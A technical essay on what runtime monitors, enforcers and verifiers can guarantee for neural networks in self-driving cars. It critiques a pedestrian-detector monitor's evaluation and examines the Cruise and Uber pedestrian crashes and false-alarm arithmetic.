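A monitor can give a final verdict only if every possible continuation of the run would lead to the same verdict. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) uses this condition to define which properties a monitor can handle. For example, a monitor can never report either a violation or success for the rule that braking must eventually follow every hazard. A car that hasn't yet braked for a hazard may still do so, and a car that has braked for every hazard so far may never brake for a later one. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) calls properties of this kind non-monitorable.

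Adding a deadline makes the rule usable. "The car brakes within 100 ms of every hazard" is a safety property, because once the car has gone more than 100 ms after a hazard without braking, nothing later in the trace can undo the violation. The monitor can report a violation only after the deadline has passed, and it can't report final success while the car is still driving, because the next hazard may lead to a violation.

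### What stopping or correcting a run can enforce

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a mechanism that monitors a program and stops it just before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. This is because the mechanism must evaluate each run separately, without information about future steps, and must reject a bad run after a finite time.

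Schneider illustrates this with a seller of services. A mechanism can ensure that after a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except serve that customer. But it can't ensure that the customer ever receives the service, because the seller may stop, and the mechanism can only halt the seller, not make it continue.

Not every safety property is enforceable either. Suppose no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program doesn't stop the clock, so the violation happens anyway. If the limit counted program steps instead of seconds, stopping the program would prevent the violation.

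*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes precise which policies a mechanism can enforce by separating the actions it can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a mechanism can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block logins. It can't enforce delivery within three time units of a request by stopping the system, because the rule is broken by a tick of the clock, which the mechanism can observe but not prevent.

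"Brake within 100 ms" has the same form as the delivery rule, so switching off the network doesn't enforce it, since the car would keep rolling. Runtime assurance can enforce it with a fallback that applies the brakes. If the brakes take 20 ms to respond, the fallback must command them within 80 ms of the hazard appearing.

*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes this stronger kind of mechanism, the edit automaton, which Jay Ligatti and colleagues introduced. Edit automata can replace, suppress or insert actions, so they can enforce some liveness properties too. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) extends the idea to physical systems, with an enforcer that can insert or delay events at any moment instead of only at fixed ticks. An enforcer can insert only actions it can carry out, though, so a fallback can't make a blocked road passable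 even if it can brake on time.

### Why watching can't establish robustness

Suppose the camera records an image and the network outputs "clear road". Whether the network is robust around this image depends on its outputs for slightly different images, which the trace doesn't contain. A monitor with only this trace can't distinguish a perfectly robust network that always outputs "clear road" from one that switches to "pedestrian" as soon as one pixel changes, because both would have produced the same trace.

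Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Some hyperproperties can't be checked by looking at one run at a time. A requirement is a k-safety property if k unfinished runs are always enough to show a violation and no further runs can undo it. Athavale and colleagues explain that global robustness is a 2-safety property when each network call counts as a run. Two nearby inputs with different answers show a violation.

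Local robustness has a reference input fixed in advance, so a single run can reveal a counterexample, as Boetius and Leue point out. If the reference is a photograph labelled "cat", and the network answers "dog" for an image within the permitted distance, local robustness fails around that photograph. A single run can refute local robustness only if somebody has already supplied the reference answer, and it can never confirm it. For a new camera image, the only reference answer is the network's own, so refuting robustness around that image takes at least one more run.

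A system's trace usually contains many network calls, and some pairs of calls may have similar inputs but different answers. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built monitors that look for such pairs. The monitor stores every input and answer, compares each new input with the earlier ones, and raises an alarm if a similar input received a different answer. It doesn't use the network's weights. Gupta and colleagues ran these monitors on networks with more than 350 million weights and inputs of about 150,000 values, and checking each decision took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds.

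They also proved that no run of a globally robust network contains such a pair, so one alarm shows that the network isn't globally robust. A run without alarms doesn't prove that the network is globally robust, because the inputs that would have exposed a fault may never have arrived. Gupta and colleagues regard this as an advantage in practice, since the monitor reacts only to faults that affect the inputs the system receives.

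Such a monitor needs a lot of memory. A monitor for an ordinary timing rule can discard old frames, but one for a hyperproperty has to keep them, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains. A camera that records 20 images a second produces 72,000 in an hour. At about 150,000 one-byte values per image, these images take up almost 11 gigabytes, and comparing the next image with each of them means comparing almost 11 billion pairs of values. Gupta and colleagues use search indexes to avoid most of these comparisons.

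### Querying the network again

A monitor could also create the missing runs by slightly altering each camera image and running the network again. Clarkson and Schneider's theory covers this case with an observer that can restart the system at any time and collect a finite set of unfinished runs. Such an observer can detect any violation of a k-safety property if it happens to try the right inputs.

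This makes monitors more powerful, but it doesn't turn them into verifiers. Testing the network on a hundred altered images is only a weak attack. Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee from repeated queries, but it may need too many runs for a moving car. A monitor could instead run a complete verifier on every camera image, but this would be white-box verification during operation, with the same limits on scale and far less time.

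Restarting also works only for the network, because a monitor can run an image classifier twice on the same image but can't drive the car twice from the same moment. To compare possible journeys, the monitor needs a simulator, as in Black-Box Simplex, and the comparison is only as reliable as that simulator.

### Why a query about one call can't state a braking deadline

No VNN-LIB query about a network alone can be equivalent to the requirement that a car brake within 100 ms of a hazard. A query concerns the function that the network computes, not how long the computation takes. Suppose two cars run the same network with the same weights, but one car's processor computes an answer in 20 ms and the other's takes 300 ms. Every query has the same answer for both cars, but only the first car can meet the braking requirement. The same argument applies to two cars with identical processors if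 one has worn brakes.

Developers can get around part of this by encoding the car in the query. Let the braking network choose a deceleration u = f(g, v) every T seconds. While the car is moving, its speed and its gap to a stationary obstacle after one step are

v′ = v − uT and g′ = g − vT + ½uT².

With T fixed at 0.1 seconds, these formulas need only addition and multiplication by constants, which VNN-LIB 2.0 permits. The query can declare one copy of the network per step and require each copy's input to match the gap and speed that the previous step produced. A network verifier can therefore accept a requirement on the car's movement, expressed as the question of whether any permitted starting state leads to a collision.

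The query grows with the time it covers. Stopping from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps. For a network the size of one from ACAS Xu, with 300 ReLUs, the query would contain 25 copies of the network and 7,500 ReLUs, and it still wouldn't cover a whole drive. Tools for closed-loop proofs describe the physical system with differential equations and use methods designed for such equations. The developer can include the processor's delay by feeding each copy an older measurement, but someone then has to determine that delay on the real machine.

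For a network that receives camera images, the encoding fails for a more basic reason. The next image depends on the next gap and speed, the road, the weather and everyone else in the street, so no short list of sums and products can produce it.

Each approach can express some requirements that the other can't, even when both are extended. A verifier can cover some requirements on the car's movement if a developer supplies a model of the car. A monitor can look for violations of robustness if it has stored or additional runs, but it can't rule them out without a proof about the network.

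### Gaps in monitoring languages

The languages for monitoring rules also limit which requirements can be expressed. In signal temporal logic, "within 0.1 seconds" contains a fixed number, but many real deadlines depend on the situation. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the gap ahead is 27 metres, it has to start braking within 0.1 seconds, but if the gap is 35 metres, it has 0.5 seconds.

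*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes this problem for messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. Each request has its own deadline, which metric first-order temporal logic can't express directly because its time limits are constants. The solution was to calculate the deadline outside the formula when the request arrives and store it with the request, so that the monitor only has to compare two times. The monitor can still check the requirement, but the code that feeds the monitor now defines part of it, so someone has to check that code too.

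*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system that blocks forbidden actions by software agents before they take effect. FORGE's rule language has no built-in notion of time, so a limit such as "no more than ten messages an hour" requires manual bookkeeping.

Some requirements are beyond both monitors and verifiers. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the mean response time over all possible runs of a system. No finite collection of runs can violate this limit for good, because further fast runs could always bring the mean down. Engineers can estimate the mean from recorded runs, or enforce the stricter rule that every response must be fast enough. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one, but may forbid acceptable behaviour.

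### The terms that somebody has to supply

A monitor can evaluate "brake within 100 ms of a hazard" only if it receives a signal when a hazard is present. Schneider describes the same problem for a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The definition of "send" must cover every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones inside the system. If the definition omits one, the program can still send messages that way after reading a file, even though the monitor enforces the rule as written.

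In a car, the definition of "hazard" may come from the same network that the monitor guards. If the network overlooks a pedestrian, the monitor detects no hazard and no deadline begins. Verification also depends on definitions. For ACAS Xu, engineers had to decide which range of angles counts as "directly ahead", and the proof doesn't cover an aircraft just outside that range. The proof also assumes the five measurements are correct, but in flight they come from sensors that may be wrong.

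The following table compares eight requirements. A verifier enforces nothing during operation, although developers can refuse to deploy a network that fails verification.

| Requirement | A verifier can | A monitor can | A fallback or filter can | Somebody must define or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change of up to 1/255 per value alters the answer for a given photograph | State it, and often prove or refute it | Detect a violation if a nearby image arrives, but not confirm robustness | Repeat the stored answer for nearby images | The reference answer and the radius |
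| No "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching | State and prove it for all such measurements | State it and check each encounter | Replace the advice | "Directly ahead", and the aircraft's positions and speeds |
| The network never brakes less hard because the gap is smaller or the speed is higher | State it with two copies, and prove it for small networks | Detect a contradictory pair of commands | Keep new commands consistent with stored ones | Gap and speed |
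| The car brakes within 100 ms of a hazard | State it only with a model of the car and its delays, for a fixed number of steps | State it, and detect a violation once the deadline has passed | Brake before the deadline | "Hazard", and every delay |
| The car never hits a stationary obstacle | State it only with a model of the car, for a fixed number of steps | State it, and warn when too little room remains | Brake while there is still enough room | Gap, speed and braking strength |
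| The car eventually reaches its destination | Not state it | State it, but never detect a violation | Not guarantee it | The destination |
| The mean braking delay over all possible drives is below 100 ms | Not state it | Estimate the mean from recorded drives | Enforce the stricter limit on every delay | "Hazard", and how often each kind of drive occurs |
| The detector reports every pedestrian within 30 metres | Check only small regions around labelled images | Detect a miss only if another source reports the person | Slow the car when the sources disagree | "Pedestrian", and the distance |

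## How well does a monitor catch the errors of a vision network?

The main evidence for Yang and Wang's method, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), is their experiment in the driving simulator CARLA. The simulated car had a forward-facing camera and used the object detector YOLOv4. The monitor checked whether the detector's confidence in a pedestrian within 30 metres exceeded 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

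The tests included 100 ordinary scenarios with clear visibility and normal traffic. Another 100 varied the rain, fog and sun angle, and used street furniture to partly hide pedestrians. In these difficult runs, the detector failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor reported 29 of those failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs and added negligible runtime overhead.

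In one of the difficult runs, the car turned a corner into low sun, and glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 10 m/s to travel 15 metres. The detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, although the person was clearly visible before and after the turn. The monitor keeps a record of objects from earlier frames, so it reported that a nearby pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area.

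### How much 31 failures can show

Yang and Wang calculate a 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate, from 0 to 3.6%, but not for the detection rate. The monitor detected 29 of 31 failures, and the same method gives an interval from 79% to 99% for that rate. The monitor might therefore miss anywhere from fewer than one failure in a hundred to about one in five.

The 3.6% false-alarm rate is a share of whole runs. If a run lasts one minute, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 28 minutes of ordinary driving, and each one could make the car brake on a clear road.

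Both intervals assume that the runs are a random sample of the driving that matters, but Yang and Wang designed the difficult runs to expose known weaknesses. Their method also tunes the rule's thresholds on ordinary and difficult scenarios, and they don't mention holding any out for the final test. If they tuned and tested on the same runs, both rates are probably too favourable.

### What counted as a failure

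A bigger problem is that Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector's output broke the requirement, which is the same requirement the monitor checks. A program that evaluates a rule correctly will find nearly all violations of that rule. The 29 detections therefore mainly show how often a failure was visible in the detector's output, and don't measure how often the detector makes dangerous mistakes that the rule permits.

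The definition also makes false alarms almost impossible, because the monitor raises an alarm only when the detector breaks the rule, and breaking the rule counts as a failure. In one case, a mailbox briefly lowered the detector's confidence in a pedestrian, and the alarm counted as a success even though the detector never lost the pedestrian. If the car had braked hard, a passenger might have considered it a false alarm. A more useful count of false alarms would include every alarm after which braking proved unnecessary, especially in the 69 difficult runs without a failure, for which Yang and Wang report no false-alarm figure.

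The 90% threshold has no clear connection to accidents either. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does link missed detections to an accident, in an example where a car approaches a stopped vehicle. A tracking program remembers objects that the detector has found, but it loses the vehicle after nine missed frames in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash.

Suppose the same counts applied to a pedestrian and a car moving at 4 m/s. The car takes 7.5 seconds to cover 30 metres, or 150 frames at 20 frames a second. Fourteen misses in a row would be 9.3% of the frames, so the detector would satisfy Yang and Wang's rule and the car would still crash. Sixteen isolated misses would violate the rule, although the tracker would never lose the pedestrian. A limit on consecutive misses would suit this system better than a percentage.

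### The missing true label

In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose an additional rule:

G(is_ped_truth → ¬is_statue_AI).

This rule means that the detector must never classify a pedestrian as a statue. The simulator can evaluate the rule because it placed the pedestrian and has the true label. A car on a real road doesn't have that label, which is why it needs the detector. Engineers can use the rule to find failures in simulation and retrain the detector on them, but they can't install it in a deployed monitor.

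A deployed monitor needs rules about signals the car has. It could report a violation when an object's label changes from "pedestrian" to "statue" between frames, or when a statue moves. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes existing monitors of this kind, which look for changing labels and disappearing objects. They can catch a mistake that starts after the detector has classified the person correctly. But if somebody stands still at the kerb and the detector labels them "statue" from the first frame, the monitors miss the error because the detector's output is consistent.

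FAME's monitor also can't report a person whom the detector never finds, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, because it has no earlier detection to use.

### From an alarm to a safe stop

Yang and Wang didn't measure whether an emergency stop or any other response to an alarm would have prevented a collision. They count an alarm as a detection even if it comes too late for the car to brake safely.

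*CARE* (2026) includes a study in the CARLA driving simulator that measured how a car responded to what it detected. The study compared ways of aiming a laser scanner that could use only a small part of a full scan. It didn't test a monitor, but its design would suit such a test. A pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, and a fixed controller braked for whatever the car detected. With 10% of a full scan, the methods that used hints from a camera detected the pedestrian at about 15 metres, and the car braked in every run. A method that relied on earlier scans detected the pedestrian at 11.9 metres, and the car braked in three of five runs.

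The car didn't hit the pedestrian in any of these runs. With the camera hints, detection came earlier and the car passed at least 5.7 metres away, compared with at least 4.0 metres without them. Nobody has published collision counts or passing distances for FAME.

### The certification claim

Yang and Wang argue that their monitor offers a path to certification under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Yang and Wang propose pairing a detector responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and a verified way to reach a safe state.

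The standard does allow engineers to split an ASIL D requirement between two elements, which it calls decomposition. It permits three combinations:

| Level of the monitor | Level the detector must then meet |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | QM |
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |

An ASIL B monitor is therefore sufficient only if the detector also meets ASIL B. But FAME assumes that nobody can verify the detector. If the detector meets only QM, the monitor and the path to the safe state must meet ASIL D in full. This may be feasible for a program as small as the monitor, but it wouldn't provide the saving that Yang and Wang describe.

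The second condition for decomposition is harder to meet, because the two elements must be sufficiently independent and each must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself. FAME's monitor takes its labels and confidence scores from the detector, so when the detector mislabels a person as a statue, the monitor fails too. A braking monitor that measures the gap with its own radar would be more independent.

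Yang and Wang also appeal to diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that a safety mechanism detects. The monitor's 93.5% is below the standard's 99% target for single-point faults at ASIL D. That target is for random hardware faults, so it doesn't strictly apply to a detector's mistakes, but it gives an idea of the evidence engineers expect. To demonstrate 99% coverage with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 300 failures without missing one.

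### The same task for a verifier

The verifiers' annual contest also includes a much smaller object detector. Ladner and colleagues describe it as YOLOv2, a predecessor of YOLOv4, with its main part replaced by a far smaller network. Its images are 52 by 52 pixels. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view, one pixel covers more than a metre at a distance of 30 metres. A pedestrian at that distance would be about half a pixel wide and one and a half pixels tall, so this detector could hardly do the task that Yang and Wang gave to YOLOv4.

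The property is also weak. The network proposes five boxes for each of 169 grid cells, or 845 boxes. The property holds if, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. It can hold even if the detector loses every other object in the picture or reports several that don't exist.

α,β-CROWN proved this property for 66 of 72 queries, and no verifier found a counterexample. The deliberately basic SuperSimple proved only eight, so most of the proofs needed more than simple bounds. On a second detector benchmark, four verifiers settled all 39 queries, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples.

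Each proof also starts from an image in which the detector already finds the object, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian the detector misses on a new street.

### Comparing frames and sensors

Some other monitors detect mistakes by comparing successive frames instead of applying a rule about confidence, on the assumption that the world changes more slowly than a detector's errors. The difficulty is choosing how long to wait before deciding. *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (2026) describes a system that chooses between perception configurations when sensors degrade. Smoothing its fault signal over time, instead of judging each frame separately, raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faulty frames and on good ones) by 3 to 8 percentage points on every recording with faults. Smoothing also reduced unnecessary switching in fog,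 at night and with a dirty lens, but it increased switching in rain because it made brief flicker from droplets look like lasting damage.

Comparing readings from different sensors can supply some of the independent evidence that FAME lacks. In the glare scenario, a radar can still measure the distance to an obstacle when the sun blinds the camera, and the disagreement reveals a problem. The comparison would help less with the statue, because a radar or laser scanner would confirm that something is there but not whether it is a person.

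Disagreement is also a poor signal when the sensors fail together or when the fault lies outside them. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), programs that combine sensors often assume that each one degrades independently. Software faults can freeze or delay the data before the comparison, and calibration faults can shift measurements in space while each sensor still appears healthy. A frozen image can also defeat Yang and Wang's confidence requirement. If the image freezes while the detector is 95% confident that a pedestrian is present, every later frame satisfies the requirement, even if the pedestrian has moved.

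### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Networks tend to perform worse on inputs unlike their training data, so a monitor could reject unfamiliar images. This method, called out-of-distribution detection, needs no true labels during operation, but it measures unfamiliarity rather than error.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested how well an image's unfamiliarity predicts that a detector will miss people in it. Their detector, YOLOv8, searched 2,693 ordinary photographs for people, and an image counted as unsafe if it missed anyone. Three established methods compared the detector's internal signals with those from training images in which it had found everyone. Their AUROC values were 0.525, 0.533 and 0.543, where guessing gives 0.5. Most of the failures evidently occurred in photographs that didn't look unusual. A familiar-looking photograph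 can still contain a small or half-hidden person who is hard to find.

The methods did better on paintings, cartoons, sketches and other unusual pictures, where two methods averaged 0.66 and 0.69. A warning that a picture is unfamiliar is more useful when unfamiliarity causes the errors.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested a monitor of this kind and two others on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the intended limits. Another compared the brightness, colour saturation and two other properties of each image with the training data. The third checked whether the network's internal signals fell within ranges recorded during correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic images.

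The three monitors together reduced the share of images with an uncaught error to 10.5%. This sounds like a large improvement, but they also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the network had handled them correctly. Dividing the results by the number of wrong and right answers makes the monitors easier to compare:

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
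| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in both columns. The first two monitors were barely better than that, and only the one that used internal signals was clearly better. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three accepted, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Most of the apparent gain came from using the network less often.

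Deliberately corrupted images were easier for the monitor that detects unfamiliar images. It caught every error under all three levels of added noise, but at the mildest level it rejected 99.8% of the images, even though the network handled more than two thirds of them correctly. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only about 16% of the errors, presumably because this blur had less effect on the four image properties the monitor uses. An aircraft could reasonably avoid camera-based landings in rare bad conditions, but it couldn't use a monitor that rejects 39% of correct answers on a clear day.

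### Monitors of internal signals

Developers can also train a monitor on examples of errors so that it predicts them directly, which requires true labels only during training. The best published result for detecting missed people comes from Zimmermann and colleagues, who combined YOLOv8's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They trained a small additional network to make the two sets of signals match on images where YOLOv8 had found everyone and differ where it had missed someone. In operation, the monitor gives a warning when the signals differ.

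This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.929 on ordinary photographs. When its threshold was set so that it wrongly rejected 5% of safe images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images it accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. Some of the gain may come from rejecting crowded photographs, in which a detector is more likely to miss at least one person.

The improvement was much smaller under unfamiliar conditions. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of unusual picture, including bad weather, the average share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both ordinary and new kinds of picture, but this contradicts its results table.

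The monitor also needs a second large network to process every image, so it lacks the simplicity that makes FAME's monitor attractive. Nobody has verified that second network either, and Zimmermann and colleagues haven't measured the delay it adds. They note that an attacker might be able to fool both networks at once.

TRIM, the monitor of laser scans, needs much less computation. Its final stage takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Yatbaz and colleagues tested it on real recordings from city driving. For each scan, they checked whether the detector had missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. It had missed at least one in 918 of the 6,019 test scans, or 15%.

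Yatbaz and colleagues also tried using the detector's own confidence as the warning. Its highest score in each scan had an AUROC of 0.436, and averaging over four scans lowered this to 0.423, both worse than guessing. They suggest that scans with a missed road user tend to contain more objects, so at least one is more likely to get a high score. This result doesn't refute Yang and Wang's rule, because that rule follows individual pedestrians.

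TRIM's false-alarm rate depends heavily on how many failures it must catch:

| Failures caught | Good scans that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | at least 92% |

At the 95% setting, the monitor would raise about 4,740 alarms on the test scans, of which about 870 would be correct. An alarm would raise the probability of a missed road user only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm would lower it to under 4%, but only about a fifth of scans would have none. A car that braked at every alarm would therefore brake most of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues accordingly recommend TRIM as one source of evidence among several, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

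## Where does runtime assurance break down in service?

In two well-documented self-driving car crashes, the sensors detected the pedestrian but the software reacted wrongly or too late. Each car had a check for danger and a fixed response to it, and those parts failed, although neither car was a Simplex system with a proved recovery region.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs this sequence from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

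Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision detection subsystem that selected the car's fallback after a crash, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. In the crash that led to the recall, the subsystem misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car's estimate of its own position was also wrong (Carrier Management, 2024).

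Full braking, the fallback in the earlier example, is a single action, so engineers can work out in advance when it is safe. Cruise's fallback was a choice between two actions, each dangerous in some situations. To choose correctly, the software needed the pedestrian's location, which the perception system had just lost. Any proof that pulling over is safe would have to assume that nobody is under the car, and the software had no reliable way to check that.

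The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk needn't be minimal. He thinks the car should have waited for its remote operators before moving. The operators connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging her by then. Cruise responded with a software update that would have kept the car still.

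An operator also needs a fallback for the whole fleet. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can't foresee every situation, so they have to monitor vehicles in service and be able to ground the fleet in severe cases. Cruise kept its driverless cars running until California suspended its permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. The company paused the rest of its driverless fleet two days later.

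### Braking held back to avoid false alarms

On 18 March 2018, a test car Uber was developing killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US transport safety board, the NTSB, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 110 metres away at that moment, and it could have stopped in little more than 40 metres.

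The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time. It therefore predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software then deliberately waited another second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

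When the one-second suppression ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the crash. The designers had specified that in this case the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the software had not alerted her when the suppression began.

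Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the pedestrian. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph. But the limit on how quickly braking force could build up meant the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level, and the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. The larger failure was that the system kept changing its label for her during the four seconds before the delay.

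Uber's worry about unexpected braking was reasonable. Cruise's 2024 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* states that such manoeuvres may increase the risk of a rear-end collision. Uber's own test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB objected to Uber's substitute for automatic braking, a single operator with a monotonous job.

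### The arithmetic of rare hazards

A monitor with a very low false-alarm rate can still be wrong nearly every time it intervenes, if real hazards are rarer still. Suppose it raises f false alarms per hour, real hazards occur h times per hour, and it catches a share d of them. The share of interventions that are needless is then

f / (f + dh).

This example assumes a monitor that catches every hazard and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per hour, or one false alarm in 1,000 hours. For a realistic hazard rate, it uses Cruise's estimate that its pull-over fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average speed of 20 mph, that is once every 500,000 to 5 million hours.

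| One real hazard every | Needless interventions per real hazard | Share of interventions that are needless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1,000 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 hours | 10 | 91% |
| 500,000 hours | 500 | 99.8% |
| 5 million hours | 5,000 | 99.98% |

The recall covered 950 cars. If each drove ten hours a day, the fleet would make nine or ten needless interventions a day and encounter a real hazard of this kind once every two to seventeen months.

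Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a needless intervention does. If there are 500 needless interventions for each real hazard, the monitor does more good than harm only if fewer than one in 500 of them causes an injury as serious as the one it prevents. Staying put after a minor collision annoys other drivers but would easily pass this test, while an emergency stop in fast, dense traffic might not.

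If a hazard occurs once in 500,000 hours, false alarms must be equally rare for half of the interventions to be justified. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million hours of driving without a false alarm. Demonstrating even the rate of 0.1% per hour takes about 3,000 hours. Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulator runs, which amount to far less driving than that.

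### Shared sensors

These figures hold only if the monitor's mistakes are independent of the network's, and often they aren't. Suppose a network misses one hazard in 1,000 and a monitor misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both miss one hazard in 100,000. If a tenth of the network's misses come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor, both miss about one in 9,200. Improving the monitor hardly helps, because even a monitor that missed nothing else would miss one hazard in 10,000 along with the network.

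The Cruise crash is an example. Koopman explains that the car diagnosed the impact using tracking data from the moments just before it. By then the tracking had become intermittent, and the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser scanners. The gap in the data that made the car lose track of her therefore also misled the subsystem that had to choose the fallback. One camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

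The dragging ended early because a wheel spun against the resistance of her body. The software treated the slip as a fault in the car's motion and stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Wheel speed is a crude signal that can't distinguish a person from a patch of ice, but it didn't depend on the tracking data.

### No safe state to fall back to

Simplex relies on a safe state, which for a car is usually a standstill. But a stopped car can block an ambulance or be hit by another vehicle. Cruise's taxis had already drawn heavy criticism for becoming stranded in traffic and obstructing emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may help explain why the car was so quick to move.

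In a 2022 recall report, Cruise describes a car that stopped because a speeding vehicle in a right-turn lane posed a risk of a front-end collision. Cruise said the car had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to end in a serious collision. However well the software chooses in such a case, neither option is a safe state in the sense that the proofs require.

If a shield's model allows other drivers to do anything, the program that builds the shield may find no safe state on a public road, because no action protects a car from someone determined to hit it. Engineers therefore have to assume that other people behave within certain limits, and the guarantee no longer holds when someone exceeds them. For example, a model might exclude behavior like that of the driver who first hit the pedestrian in San Francisco, who braked only after the impact and then fled.

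### Too little time, or the wrong model

When the pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane, the car was 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) away and travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s). It hit her 0.78 seconds later. Exponent calculated that braking the instant she entered the lane would have avoided the collision. Braking at 8 m/s², as in the earlier example, the car needs 4.2 metres to stop, which leaves 2.3 metres, or 0.28 seconds, for detection, decision and brake response. The car's collision checker predicted the impact 0.37 seconds after she entered the lane, and the braking command followed 0.16 seconds later.

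A faster checker or a lower speed would have helped. If half a second passes before the brakes take effect, a car can stop within 6.6 metres only from about 16 mph or less. The car's predictions justified slowing down, since 4.8 seconds before its own impact, the paths it predicted for the other vehicle and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But the software didn't consider collisions between other road users, and a monitor whose rule covers only the car's own path would miss them too.

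A monitor can have plenty of time to act and still fail because its predictions are wrong. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* of 2023 concerns software that could mispredict how articulated vehicles move. The front and rear of such a vehicle can follow different paths, so a gap that would be sufficient for a rigid vehicle may be too small. According to the NTSB, the design of Uber's system didn't consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Changing the braking threshold can't make up for a hazard that the model leaves out.

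### Two systems with one set of brakes

Uber's car was a modified Volvo with Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever that software was driving. The two companies said this was because the radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

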